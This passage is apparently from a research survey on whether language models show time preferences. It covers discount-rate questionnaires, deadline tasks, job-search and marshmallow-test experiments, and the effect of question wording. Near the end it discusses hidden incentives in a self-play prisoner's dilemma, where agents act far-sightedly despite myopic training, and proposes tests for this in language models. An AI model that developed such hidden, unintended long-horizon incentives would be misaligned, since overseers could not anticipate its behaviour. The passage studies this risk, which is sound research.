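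Playing a heroin user raised the discount rate k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models. Among people, the heroin group's rate was about 1.9 times the control group's. The models' rates moved in the right direction, but this is weak evidence because one or two different answers out of 27 could produce a change of this size. Even in the role of a heroin user, Qwen3-4B had less than a third of the discount rate of people who did not use heroin. If the models had reproduced the published results, their rates would have been much higher both with and without the role.

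A weakness in the questionnaire makes the low scores harder to interpret. The items that require the most patience also offer the smallest percentage gain:

| Item | Gain from waiting | k at which both options are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 80 dollars today or 85 in 157 days | 6% | 0.0004 |
| 69 dollars today or 85 in 91 days | 23% | 0.0025 |
| 55 dollars today or 75 in 61 days | 36% | 0.006 |
| 25 dollars today or 60 in 14 days | 140% | 0.1 |

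All 27 items follow this order. A respondent could therefore ignore the delays, wait whenever the later sum is at least 20% larger, and get a k of 0.0016 with perfect consistency. Three of the four models had this k, although their consistency was 93%. The questionnaire cannot distinguish a patient discounter from a respondent who follows such a percentage rule.

*Sparks of Rationality* varied the delay and the percentage gain separately, so their effects can be separated. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B required a larger premium for a longer wait, as discounting predicts, though it discounted only weakly over short delays. This agrees with its low Kirby score. Qwen3-4B, also with reasoning on, required a smaller premium for a longer wait. No positive discount rate describes such choices, yet the questionnaire gave Qwen3-4B a k of 0.0025. The two tests used different modes, which may explain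 part of this contrast.

### Why the verdict reversed

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Study | Models | Delay between payments | People for comparison | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 1 month to 3 years | Published studies with rates below 100% a year | Less patient |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 month | Americans doing the same tasks | Slightly more patient |
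| Ross and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1 month to 50 years | A 1991 experiment with the same design | Less patient |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Qwen3, Gemini, Claude | 7 to 186 days | The 1999 study with the same questionnaire | Much more patient |

Most of the conflict between the findings of Goli and Singh and those of Rios-Sialer and colleagues comes from the human benchmark. Suppose GPT-4 had answered the Kirby questionnaire using the 119% yearly discount rate it showed for dollars. It would have valued 85 dollars in 91 days at 69.93 dollars and narrowly chosen to wait rather than take 69 dollars today. It would have valued 85 dollars in 157 days at about 61 dollars and taken 80 dollars today instead. Answering every item this way gives a k of 0.0016, the same score as Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude in 2026.

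This calculation assumes exponential discounting and no noise. If GPT-4 instead discounted hyperbolically, with the same proportional loss of value over the extra year, its k would be about 0.0036. That is higher than the 2026 scores but still less than a third of the human benchmark, so the "impatient" GPT-4 would probably have looked patient on the questionnaire.

The 2026 scores correspond to yearly discount rates of 58% to 91%, at most about half below GPT-4's 119%. The human benchmark changed much more, from no more than 30% in the dollar and kroner studies to about 475% in the 1999 control group. Part of that gap probably arises because the Kirby rewards are small and people tend to discount small sums more steeply.

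Ross and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on the same kind of choices. The range of delays might explain their result, but the benchmark can't. The table compares a person at the human benchmark with a chooser that discounts at a constant 119% a year.

| Delay | Value left, person with k = 0.013 per day | Value left, constant 119% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 72% | 94% |
| 6 months | 30% | 68% |
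| 1 year | 17% | 46% |
| 5 years | 4% | 2% |
| 10 years | 2% | 0.04% |

The constant-rate chooser is more patient than the person for delays of less than about four years and less patient for longer ones. It could therefore look patient on the Kirby test, where all the delays are shorter than that, and impatient in the waiting game, where they extend to 50 years. But GPT-4 is unlikely to discount at a constant rate, because its answers in the waiting game fitted the hyperbolic formula almost perfectly. The size of the reward may matter more. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and if GPT-4 does not, it would look impatient beside them in the waiting game, which used 1,000 dollars.

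The same model can also look patient under one method and impatient under another. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues adjusted the later sum on each Kirby item until Qwen3-4B switched, its median discount rate k was 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire score and above the human benchmark. GPT-3.5 likewise chose by date in one experiment and looked patient in another.

These examples weaken the case that newer models are more patient because of better training or greater size. Size is a poor explanation, since Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters and scored the same as the commercial models. It also isn't clear that newer models have stopped behaving like early ones. GPT-3.5 mostly took the earlier date whatever the interest rate, and Qwen3-4B did something similar in the item-by-item search by Rios-Sialer and colleagues when it wrote out its reasoning before choosing. On 17 of the 27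 items, it did not switch to the later sum even when that sum was 20 times the immediate one. When it played the role of a heroin user, it did not switch on 24 items. The questionnaire results appeared in June 2026, so they don't cover models released in the second half of the year.

The remaining explanation is that models treat the choice as an interest-rate problem. If a model compared each offer with a savings account that pays 5% a year, it would wait on all 27 Kirby items, because even the least generous offers pay nearly 6%. It would get the lowest possible score, 0.00016, which is a tenth of what Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude scored. GPT-4 in 2023 fit this pattern even less, since it refused most offers that paid 25% or more.

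Mazyaki and colleagues questioned a model that described calculating what a typical person would choose. A model that did this should score near 0.013. The 2026 models fall between these two predictions, so neither calculation alone explains their scores. GPT-4's explanations to Goli and Singh also suggest a mixture of considerations, including urgent needs, other uses for the money and the risk of waiting. It wrote more about risk as the delay grew, so some apparent impatience may be doubt about what will happen in the meantime.

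Researchers could test whether a model chooses by percentage gain alone by keeping the amounts fixed and changing only the delay. A model with a k of 0.0016 should choose 85 dollars later over 69 dollars today if the wait is shorter than about 145 days, and the 69 dollars if it is longer. A model that uses only the 23% gain would make the same choice for a delay of a month as for one of ten years.

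## Whether the answers reflect a stable preference

A discount rate describes a preference only if the choices behind it stay the same when nothing relevant changes. Listing the later payment first or labelling the options X and Y instead of A and B should not affect the choices. A deadline should affect them, and an instruction to think about the future reasonably can. When researchers varied all of these, some models responded to the relevant details, while others followed the order of the options or gave the same answer every time.

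### Telling a model to be patient

Mazyaki and colleagues gave 12 models from six companies a list of eight choices between an earlier and a later payment. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment came in one week and fell from 20 cents in the first row to 13 cents in the last. Each model reported the row where it first preferred to wait, and the researchers calculated a discount factor from that row. For example, a model that first waits when the earlier payment is 19 cents values the later 20 cents at about 19, which gives a factor of 0.95 for the three extra weeks.

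The models answered under 12 different instructions, including one to be future-oriented and one to be present-oriented. The researchers define manipulability as the difference between the average discount factors under these two instructions:

manipulability = β(future-oriented) − β(present-oriented)

On this list, β ranges from 0.62 to 0.95, so the highest possible score is 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. Some others, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply, not less, when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma each gave identical answers in every trial, while GPT-4o and the smaller of two Llama models gave varying answers to the same question.

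A model may have a preference even if a single sentence can move it from one end of the list to the other, just as a person who agrees to answer like a spendthrift gives different answers but still has preferences. The two responsive models followed an instruction, which at least shows that they understood the list. They also took the earlier money when told that they were living through a disaster, and leaned toward waiting in the role of a finance minister. None of the 12 models reacted to being told that they lived in Iran, the USA or Europe.

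When told to answer as an AI, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini leaned toward waiting. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that models able to reason about time orientation come to see themselves as future-oriented. Their answers are weak evidence of a default preference, because "act as an AI agent" also assigns a role, and the models may simply have played it as a patient one.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because it could reflect a firm preference, a stock answer or noise. A model that always picks the same row scores zero, and a model that picks rows at random also scores zero on average. The score is also a poor measure of how patient a model is. A discount factor of 0.95 over three weeks compounds to a discount rate of about 143% a year, so choosers who discount at 5% and at 140% a year would both switch at 19 cents.

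### A deadline that only one payment can meet

Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied both details that should matter and details that shouldn't in the same experiment. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also stated a deadline of between one month and 50 years. Each model received 960 prompts, which combined ten deadline settings (including no deadline), three larger sums, two orders, two label styles and eight descriptions of the situation.

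With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the six-month payment arrives in time. A payment that misses the deadline is useless however patient the model is, so a model that chooses the ten-year payment has failed to apply the deadline. The table gives the share of answers in which each model chose the ten-year payment. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a later version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without reasoning, and the original Qwen3-4B also ran with its reasoning off.

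| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 seems undecided at deadlines of one to five years because it usually chose whichever payment was listed first. Swapping the two changed its choice in at least 94% of cases. At six months and ten years, where the deadline exactly matches one of the payment dates, its answers didn't depend on the order at all. It may have been matching the deadline to a date in the options without working out which payment would arrive in time.

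Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's answers don't fit Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation of such order effects as a sign of indifference. If the model had been indifferent between the two payments, raising the later one from 100,000 to 500,000 dollars should have made it prefer the later one, but its choice still followed the order in which the options were presented.

Most small open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer chose correctly less than half the time. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. Language models therefore don't all fail in this way, and results from a small model may not carry over to larger ones.

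Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' scores to a rule of thumb, which is to take the six-month payment whenever the deadline is under ten years. Their evidence doesn't settle this, because the later payment always came after ten years and missed every shorter deadline, so correct reasoning gives the same answers. The researchers point out that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 start choosing by the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. But both payments arrive in time for those deadlines, so the deadline gives no reason to prefer either one, and these two models also choose by option order when there is no deadline.

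A model could also score perfectly by choosing the payment date closest to the deadline. A seven-year deadline would expose that rule, because the ten-year payment is closer but comes too late. Researchers could test for the ten-year cutoff by moving the later payment to four years and setting a five-year deadline. A model that uses the cutoff would still take the 20,000 dollars, even though the much larger sum would arrive in time.

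### Preferences when there is no deadline

Without a deadline, neither choice is a mistake, so the answers can show a preference. The table gives the share that chose the ten-year payment in each order.

| Model | Ten-year payment listed second | Ten-year payment listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
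| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

The top three models favoured the ten-year payment whether it came first or second. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly chose whichever payment came second, but because it chose the ten-year payment 62% of the time averaged over both orders, it looks as if it has a mild preference for waiting. Two models can therefore have similar averages when only one of them has a stable preference, so researchers need to report the two orders separately.

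Even the stable answers reveal little about discounting. The $500,000 option is 25 times the smaller sum but takes only 20 times as long to arrive, so a hyperbolic discounter would choose it at any discount rate k. For $300,000, a hyperbolic discounter would wait if k is below about 0.015 per day, which includes the human benchmark of 0.013. Only waiting for $100,000 requires real patience, with a k below about 0.0015. GPT-5.4 chose the $100,000 option 62.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 81% of the time, while both always chose the $300,000 option. One would expect these results from models that weigh the sum against the delay.

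Qwen3-4B chose the 100,000 dollars 97% of the time, although its questionnaire score of 0.0025 predicts the six-month payment. The much larger sums could explain the gap. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran an item-by-item search on the questionnaire, and its results are harder to explain. A chooser with one discount rate should switch at the same k on every item, but Qwen3-4B's highest k was 0.657, about 36 times its median. Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin user and reasoning before it answered, chose 54 dollars in 117 days over 54 dollars today, which no positive discount rate allows.

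### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues present the strongest evidence that larger models have coherent preferences. They asked 23 models to compare pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers, for example, a parrot to a car, the car to a holiday and the holiday to the parrot. No consistent ranking can describe such choices. The chance of a cycle fell as models grew and was below 1% in the largest ones.

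This consistency holds within one way of asking the question. The standard version described two "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state the model would prefer. A critic who reran the released code argued that models may read this as asking which news they would rather hear. For example, someone can be pleased to hear about an unexpected gift of 30 dollars but unwilling to let a stranger die for it.

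The critic therefore reworded the options. Each had said only that some people would be saved, and the new version added that the people in the other option would die. The table shows how many lives in one group were worth one life in another, as implied by GPT-4o's answers.

| Comparison | Original wording | Cost spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

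GPT-4o ranked the groups in the same order under both wordings, but the large differences between the groups mostly disappeared when the wording changed. The critic concluded that a model may have consistent values within one wording but no single set that carries over to other situations.

The original study's first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so there was no reason to expect identical values. He accepted that the question should have made clearer whether choosing one option ruled out the other. He also agreed that the models have no single set of values, and reported that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He still considers the values meaningful, but thinks they depend on how much the model can reason before answering.

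This reply defends the claim that models rank outcomes consistently, but it concedes that the size of a measured preference depends on how the question is asked. This matters for time preference because a discount rate measures how strong a preference is. A model could prefer larger sums to smaller ones and sooner payments to later ones under every wording, while its discount rate, k, varied severalfold. The critic reran only the questions about lives, and the effect may be smaller for delayed money, where it is fairly obvious that taking one payment means giving up the other. Researchers could check by adding "and nothing today" to the later option and "and nothing later" to the earlier one.

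The critic also objected that the models did nothing but answer "A" or "B". The author pointed to a test in which models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and mostly named the one that their earlier choices had ranked highest. He argued that giving an answer is a form of action for a language model. The critic replied that no painting was in danger and that a model can easily tell this. Agreement between two kinds of hypothetical answer makes it less likely that the A-or-B format produced the preference, but it can't show what a model would do when its choice has consequences.

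### How miscalculation can look like hyperbolic discounting

A consistent curve might also come from the difficulty of the arithmetic. To value 50 dollars in a year, an exponential discounter has to apply a monthly discount 12 times, which most people can't do accurately in their heads. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether such errors produce the hyperbolic pattern in people. They gave 500 people ordinary choices about delayed money and "atemporal mirrors", which involved the same calculation but no delay. For example, the mirror of 50 dollars in 12 months was 50 dollars "shrunk" 12 times by 4%, with the result payable immediately.

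In the mirror, $50 shrinks by 4% twelve times, so the correct answer is 50 × 0.96^12, or about $30.60. Any other answer can cost the participant money. People still undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times. Although the mirror involves no delay, the discount rate implied by their answers fell as the number of steps rose, and the fall was 86% as steep as in the choices about delayed money.

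The pattern appears whenever someone adjusts too little for the number of steps. Suppose a person's answers mix the correct value (70%) with a fixed guess of one half (30%). The correct loss is 39% a year in every row of the table.

| Number of 4% steps | Correct share left | Person's answer | Yearly loss implied by the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 82% | 90% |
| 12 | 61% | 58% | 42% |
| 84 | 3% | 17% | 22% |

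This person seems very impatient about the next month and quite patient about the next seven years, but has only made a crude estimate.

Other results from Enke and colleagues support this explanation. People who placed a low value on the mirrors also tended to place a low value on delayed payments, with a correlation of 0.34. In a separate experiment, people who were certain of their answers discounted almost exponentially. When the researchers wrote amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, such as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" for 40 dollars, choices became more hyperbolic.

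The hyperbolic curve that Mazeika and colleagues found in GPT-4o could therefore come from an exponential discounter that calculates badly. Models that must answer with a single letter can't write out a calculation, which makes errors more likely. But the hyperbolic fit improved as models scored higher on a test of general knowledge. If errors caused the curve, more capable models should make fewer of them and become less hyperbolic. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the weaker models may have answered too erratically for any curve to fit. A capable model may also have copied the human curve.

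### A network that has only seen arithmetic

In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small transformer, with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations and no human text. One such equation is 0.8\*1 + 0.8^2\*10 = 7.2, which is how an exponential discounter would value a payment of 1 after one period and 10 after two. In one version, the numbers appeared about as often as they do in real life, so small amounts were much more common than large ones.

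The researchers wrote each human choice problem as an equation, recorded the network's internal activations and fitted a regression that used them to predict how often people chose each option. The network itself made no choices. The table gives the share of the variation in people's choices about delayed money that each method explained in two datasets.

| Method | Smaller dataset (221 people) | Larger dataset (12,906 people) |
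|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic network, realistic numbers | 68% | 96% |
| Same network, trained without correct answers | 61% | 80% |
| Same network, untrained | 11% | 21% |
| Hyperbolic formula | 53% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B, internal activations | 67% | 98% |
| Llama 3 70B, its own choices | 4% | 3% |

The comparison with the hyperbolic formula favors the network, because the formula has only a discount rate to adjust, while the regression could use hundreds of activations and was fitted to the human choices themselves. The network also did fairly well when its training equations lacked answers and had random signs, so much of its success doesn't depend on learning to calculate correctly.

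More relevantly, the network represented delay on a roughly hyperbolic curve, although its training equations used only exponential discounting. Zhu and colleagues found this by reducing the network's activations for discount factors from 0.99^0 to 0.99^30 to a single dimension, where distant times lay closer together than near ones. Networks trained on evenly distributed numbers showed less of this distortion, and so did Llama 3. The numbers a network is trained on can thus produce a hyperbolic shape, even if it was never trained on text about people, money or waiting.

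That makes a hyperbolic curve weaker evidence of a time preference, but it doesn't show that habits with numbers cause the curves in chatbots. Llama 3's activations, for example, predicted human choices about as well as the arithmetic network's did, but its own answers hardly matched those choices. Information inside a model can therefore resemble human valuation without determining what the model chooses.

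### A control task for language models

Atemporal mirrors would help to separate these explanations in a language model. Researchers could give the model one list of choices with delays and a matching list with shrinking steps, then compare the curves. The shrink factor should match the model's own discounting over short delays. At a k of 0.0016 per day, a payment delayed by a month keeps about 95% of its value, so steps of 5% would be suitable. Each list should appear in both option orders, and the model should answer once with a single letter and once after writing out its reasoning.

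Enke and colleagues also found a sign of hyperbolic discounting that miscalculation did not produce. When they moved both payments four to six months into the future, people became more patient about the same interval, and their implied yearly impatience fell by about 4 percentage points. In the mirrors, the equivalent change raised it by about 4 points. Adding this comparison gives three sets of predictions:

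| Explanation | Curve with delays | Curve with shrinking steps | Moving both payments later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting with calculation errors | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic | No gain in patience |
| Hyperbolic discounting, whether preferred or copied from people | Hyperbolic | Exponential | More patience |
| Exponential discounting without errors | Exponential | Exponential | No change |

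The reasoning condition provides a further check, because a model that writes out its steps can calculate 0.96^12 almost exactly. Its curve for shrinking steps should therefore become exponential. If the curve for delays also becomes exponential, calculation errors probably caused its hyperbolic shape, but if it stays hyperbolic, they can't be the cause.

Atemporal mirrors, which are matched questions without delays, can't distinguish a preference from a copied human habit, since either would bend the curve only in the questions with delays. A model that copies the published experiments might even reproduce the effect of moving both payments later. Testing new amounts and delays might not rule out copying, because a habit learned from thousands of human examples could extend to them too. If the habit extended reliably, across wordings and option orders, it would predict the model's choices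 as well as a preference would.

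## What step-by-step decisions reveal

The choices discussed so far were one-off, and the language model never had to wait for anything. In a task with several steps, an agent can show patience by giving up something now for a chance of something better later. Economists' standard example is job search. In John McCall's 1970 model, an unemployed worker receives one job offer a day and either accepts it permanently or waits for the next. Cook and colleagues gave this problem to language models and inferred their discount factors from the offers they accepted.

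### How the lowest acceptable offer reveals patience

A worker who refuses an offer receives an unemployment benefit of b for the day and a new offer tomorrow. A worker who accepts a wage of w receives it every day from now on. With a discount factor of β per day, that job is worth w + βw + β²w and so on, which adds up to w/(1 − β). The reservation wage, R, is the lowest offer worth accepting. At exactly that wage, accepting and refusing are equally good:

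R/(1 − β) = b + β · E[max(w, R)]/(1 − β)

E stands for the average over tomorrow's possible offers. If tomorrow's offer is above R, the worker takes it. If not, the worker waits again, and waiting is always worth as much as a job that pays R. Multiplying both sides by 1 − β and writing max(w, R) as R + max(w − R, 0) gives:

R − b = β/(1 − β) · E[max(w − R, 0)]

The left side is what the worker loses today by turning down R and living on the benefit. The right side is the average improvement from tomorrow's offer, multiplied by the combined weight of all the days the worker would enjoy it.

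Suppose every offer from 0 to 100 is equally likely and the benefit is 20. The average improvement over a reservation wage R is then (100 − R)²/200. A worker with a reservation wage of 30 gives up 10 today for an average improvement of 24.5. So β/(1 − β) is 10/24.5, or 0.41, and β is 0.29.

| Reservation wage | Loss today | Average improvement tomorrow | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 24.5 | 0.29 |
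| 60 | 40 | 8 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 60 | 2 | 0.97 |

A worker who accepts less than 20 would be better off on the benefit, and no β between 0 and 1 can explain that.

In Cook and colleagues' task, each round also has a chance p of being the last, so β(1 − p) replaces β in the formula. For a worker with a β of 0.99, the reservation wage in this example should fall from 84 to 74 to 56 as p rises from 1% to 5% to 20%.

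### Eight models look for work

The researchers tested eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, all small by current standards. Each prompt gave the benefit, the average and spread of the offers, the chance of ending and one current offer, and the model answered yes or no. The researchers asked about many offers under the same conditions to look for the point where the model switched from refusing to accepting.

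Many models recognised McCall's problem in early trials, so the researchers also wrote two disguised versions with the same mathematics. In one, the model sells a good in a market and the benefit becomes a reserve price. In the other, it owns a financial asset, the benefit becomes a dividend, and the task ends when the market collapses instead of when the worker dies.

Before estimating β, Cook and colleagues checked whether the answers fitted the theory. They counted a model as having a reservation wage only if a switching point described its answers better than a constant chance of accepting, it accepted more often above that point than below it, and it erred less than half the time on each side. A β existed only if the reservation wage was also at least as high as the benefit. The table gives the number of cases that entered their regressions. The last two columns are sums of their regression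 coefficients for average conditions, with a benefit no higher than the average offer.

| Model | Cases with a reservation wage | Cases with a β | β as asset owner | β as job seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 874 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 736 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 626 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 700 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 324 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
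| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 273 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 | 226 | 186 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 134 | almost none | | |

Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted nearly every offer. Gemma 3, the largest, almost always had a clear reservation wage, but about a fifth of its reservation wages had no matching β. Dropping such cases raises the average β, because in most of them the model would accept a wage below the benefit.

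Average β ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 across models and framings. In the example above, that range corresponds to reservation wages of about 27 to 57. For nearly every combination of model and framing, β had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 across conditions. Even 0.8 is extreme as a daily discount factor, because it would make 100 dollars in 30 days worth 12 cents today, compared with 72 dollars for a person at the human benchmark from the Kirby questionnaire.

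Presenting the task as job search instead of asset trading raised β in four models, lowered it in two and left one unchanged. In Mistral Small 3.1, β more than tripled. Cook and colleagues suggest that the job version leads models to draw on what they have learned about McCall's problem, which makes most of them more patient but OLMo 2 and Phi 4 less patient. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible. Theirs is hard to refute because it allows for shifts in both directions, and the versions differ in more than familiarity, since the job version ends in death and the asset version in a market collapse. By contrast, giving the models detailed personas to play explained at most 6% of the variation in the results.

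The two reasoning variants of Phi 4, which Microsoft trained further on mathematics and logic, did worse than the ordinary version. They accepted more offers below the benefit and produced fewer than half as many usable values of β. Phi 4 Reasoning Plus often refused offers above its own switching point or accepted offers below it.

### Does a low β mean impatience?

The job prompt tells the model to maximise its lifetime income. A dollar counts the same on every day of that lifetime, so a worker who follows the instruction has a β of 1 and gives later pay less weight only because of the chance of dying. The disguised versions also set the largest total as the goal, so a β of 0.5 means, first of all, that the model didn't follow the instruction.

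The model may have tried to find the best reservation wage and miscalculated. The calculation takes several steps of algebra, and a rough guess loses little income. The table uses the earlier example with a benefit of 20 and adds a 5% chance of ending each day.

| Reservation wage | β implied by that wage | Expected lifetime income lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.31 | 19% |
| 50 | 0.74 | 8% |
| 60 | 0.88 | 4% |
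| 76 | 1.00 | none |

The estimate of β magnifies small mistakes. A worker who takes any above-average offer earns 92% of the best possible income, but appears to value tomorrow's pay at only about three quarters of today's.

If models used a rule like this, their apparent patience would also change with conditions unrelated to patience. Ignoring the chance of ending, accepting any offer above 50 implies a β of 0.80 when the benefit is 0, 0.71 when it is 20 and 0.44 when it is 40. A higher average offer would raise β. Estimated β did rise with the average offer in six of the seven models, and it fell as the benefit rose in all three Phi 4 models and Mistral Small 3.2. Gemma 3 showed neither pattern clearly. It also waited for higher offers when the spread of offers was wider, as the theory requires, because a wider spread makes an excellent offer more likely.

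A worker should accept a lower wage when the task is likelier to end, but most models' reservation wages hardly changed with the chance of ending. A one-standard-deviation rise in the average offer, by comparison, moved them by 24 to 48. OLMo 2 held out for slightly more when the task was likelier to end. An impatient worker would also react weakly. With a β of 0.5, raising the chance of ending from 1% to 20% lowers the reservation wage in the example only from 39 to 34. With a β of 0.8, close to Gemma 3's estimate as a job seeker, it falls from 56 to 46. The lack of reaction is therefore most informative for Gemma 3, though less so if the researchers varied the chance of ending only slightly.

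Poor calculation may not explain everything. The reasoning variants of Phi 4 made more erratic choices than ordinary Phi 4, though they would be expected to calculate better. Their β was closer to 1 than ordinary Phi 4's when acting as job seekers, but further from 1 when acting as asset owners. Either the extra reasoning didn't reliably help with this problem or something other than arithmetic went wrong.

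This experiment is also only a limited test of acting over time, because each offer came in a separate prompt. A model that refused an offer never received the benefit, saw the next offer or learned how the search ended. This makes no difference for a perfect planner, because every day of the search looks the same and the best reservation wage never changes. But a real agent who plans to hold out for 60 may accept 45 after two weeks of bad offers. The answers show the model's plan for the search but not whether it would stick to that plan, so they are closer to stated than to revealed preferences.

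### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In the Stanford marshmallow test, a child could have one treat now or wait and have two. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted this test into up to 20 decisions in sequence for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each step, the prompt stated how many minutes had passed, and the model answered "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2.

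In 19,200 runs, the model waited to the end 76% of the time. It ate at the first opportunity in 12.5% of runs and later in nearly 12%. The later cases are odd because, under both exponential and hyperbolic discounting, someone willing to wait 20 minutes for double the reward should be even more willing with ten minutes left. Some of these choices may be random, since a small chance of eating at every step adds up over a long run. Seeing what other agents did explains little, because the share of runs that reached the end differed by only about one percentage point with and without that information.

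The model ate mostly because of the roles it was given. In many runs, the prompt assigned it an age and a degree of craving for sweets. When it played a child, its odds of eating in any given minute were 66 times as high as when it played an adult. When Manakina and colleagues removed both details from the prompt, almost every run reached the end. Requiring the model to question itself before each decision made it slightly less likely to wait, with 74% of runs reaching the end instead of 78%.

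Waiting 20 steps to double a reward requires a β of at least 0.97 per step. That is far above the job-search estimates, plausibly because this task requires only seeing that 2 is more than 1. The comparison is loose because the tasks used different models, and Gemini's training data very likely included the marshmallow test and its moral that waiting is wise.

### Saving and spending

Saving decisions also unfold over many periods, but a rule of thumb can distort the discount factors inferred from them in the opposite direction. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) collects a language model's recommendations for saving and investing over a lifetime. It then estimates the discount factor β and the degree of risk aversion that bring a standard life-cycle model closest to the recommended wealth and share of stocks. If people followed the advice exactly, the model would need an unrealistically high β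 to match their behavior.

Yet the advice didn't consistently favour the future. Recommended spending closely followed income, whereas the life-cycle model drew on savings after a job loss to keep spending almost steady. Advice to live within one's current income produces large savings and hence a high β, much as taking any above-average job produces a low β. The advice also concerns someone else's money, so it is weak evidence of what a language model would do with its own.

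*STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, includes problems about spreading spending over time that require discounting. In 36% of its wrong answers to these problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated two years of future income as if it all arrived after one year. At 10% interest, two yearly payments of 100 are worth about 174 now, but this mistake gives 182. An economist who inferred β from such an answer would overestimate the model's patience. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but it shows that miscalculation can bias the estimate in either direction.

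Cook and colleagues cite more favourable results from Hao and Xie, in which models smoothed their spending over time roughly as standard theory predicts. Simulated economies are of limited use as evidence, because running for many periods doesn't by itself require a model to plan beyond the current one. In EconAgent, a 2024 simulation that *EconAI* (2026) describes, a language model makes each household's choices one period at a time.

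### A prisoner's dilemma against a later self

A much simpler task can isolate the weight an agent gives to the next step. In Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent is its own previous choice. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
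| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever happened last round, cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile only for an agent with β above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects loses 0.5.

The researchers trained small reinforcement learners with a discount factor of zero, which should all have learned to defect. With ordinary training, they did. When an outer loop regularly replaced the worst fifth of a group with copies of the best fifth, many cooperated, because agents that tended to cooperate scored higher. Moving the agents between copies of the game largely removed this effect, because a different agent then received the benefit of each choice to cooperate.

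Three out of five runs of Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time even with a discount factor of zero and without selection by an outer loop. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets a reward of 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects. If it repeats itself more than three quarters of the time, its reward estimate is higher for cooperation, although defecting would earn more in every round. An agent can therefore act as if it cared about the next round while giving it no weight.

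No one appears to have published results from this test on a language model. Krueger and colleagues designed it to compare training methods, and their agents had a single adjustable number. A language model would first have to learn what the rewards are. A researcher could describe them in the prompt, but the result might then depend on the wording, and a model told to maximise its total score would cooperate because it was following instructions.

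Alternatively, researchers could fine-tune the model on each round's reward alone and see whether it still cooperates. That would be more worrying, since cooperation would earn it less reward in every round. Even so, the model could be imitating far-sighted people from its training text or recognising the published test. An unfamiliar story with the same rewards would reduce that risk. Varying how much reward the model gives up by cooperating would also give a direct estimate of β. An agent that gives up 0.7 now to gain 1 in the next round, but won't give up 0.9, has a β between those values. This test involves almost no calculation, so it is a useful companion to the job search.

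### Does a model give up accuracy now for easier predictions later?

Some early tests examined whether a model gives weight to future words within a single answer. A model could, in principle, choose a slightly less likely word now because it makes later words easier to predict. That would go beyond looking ahead to choose the next word.

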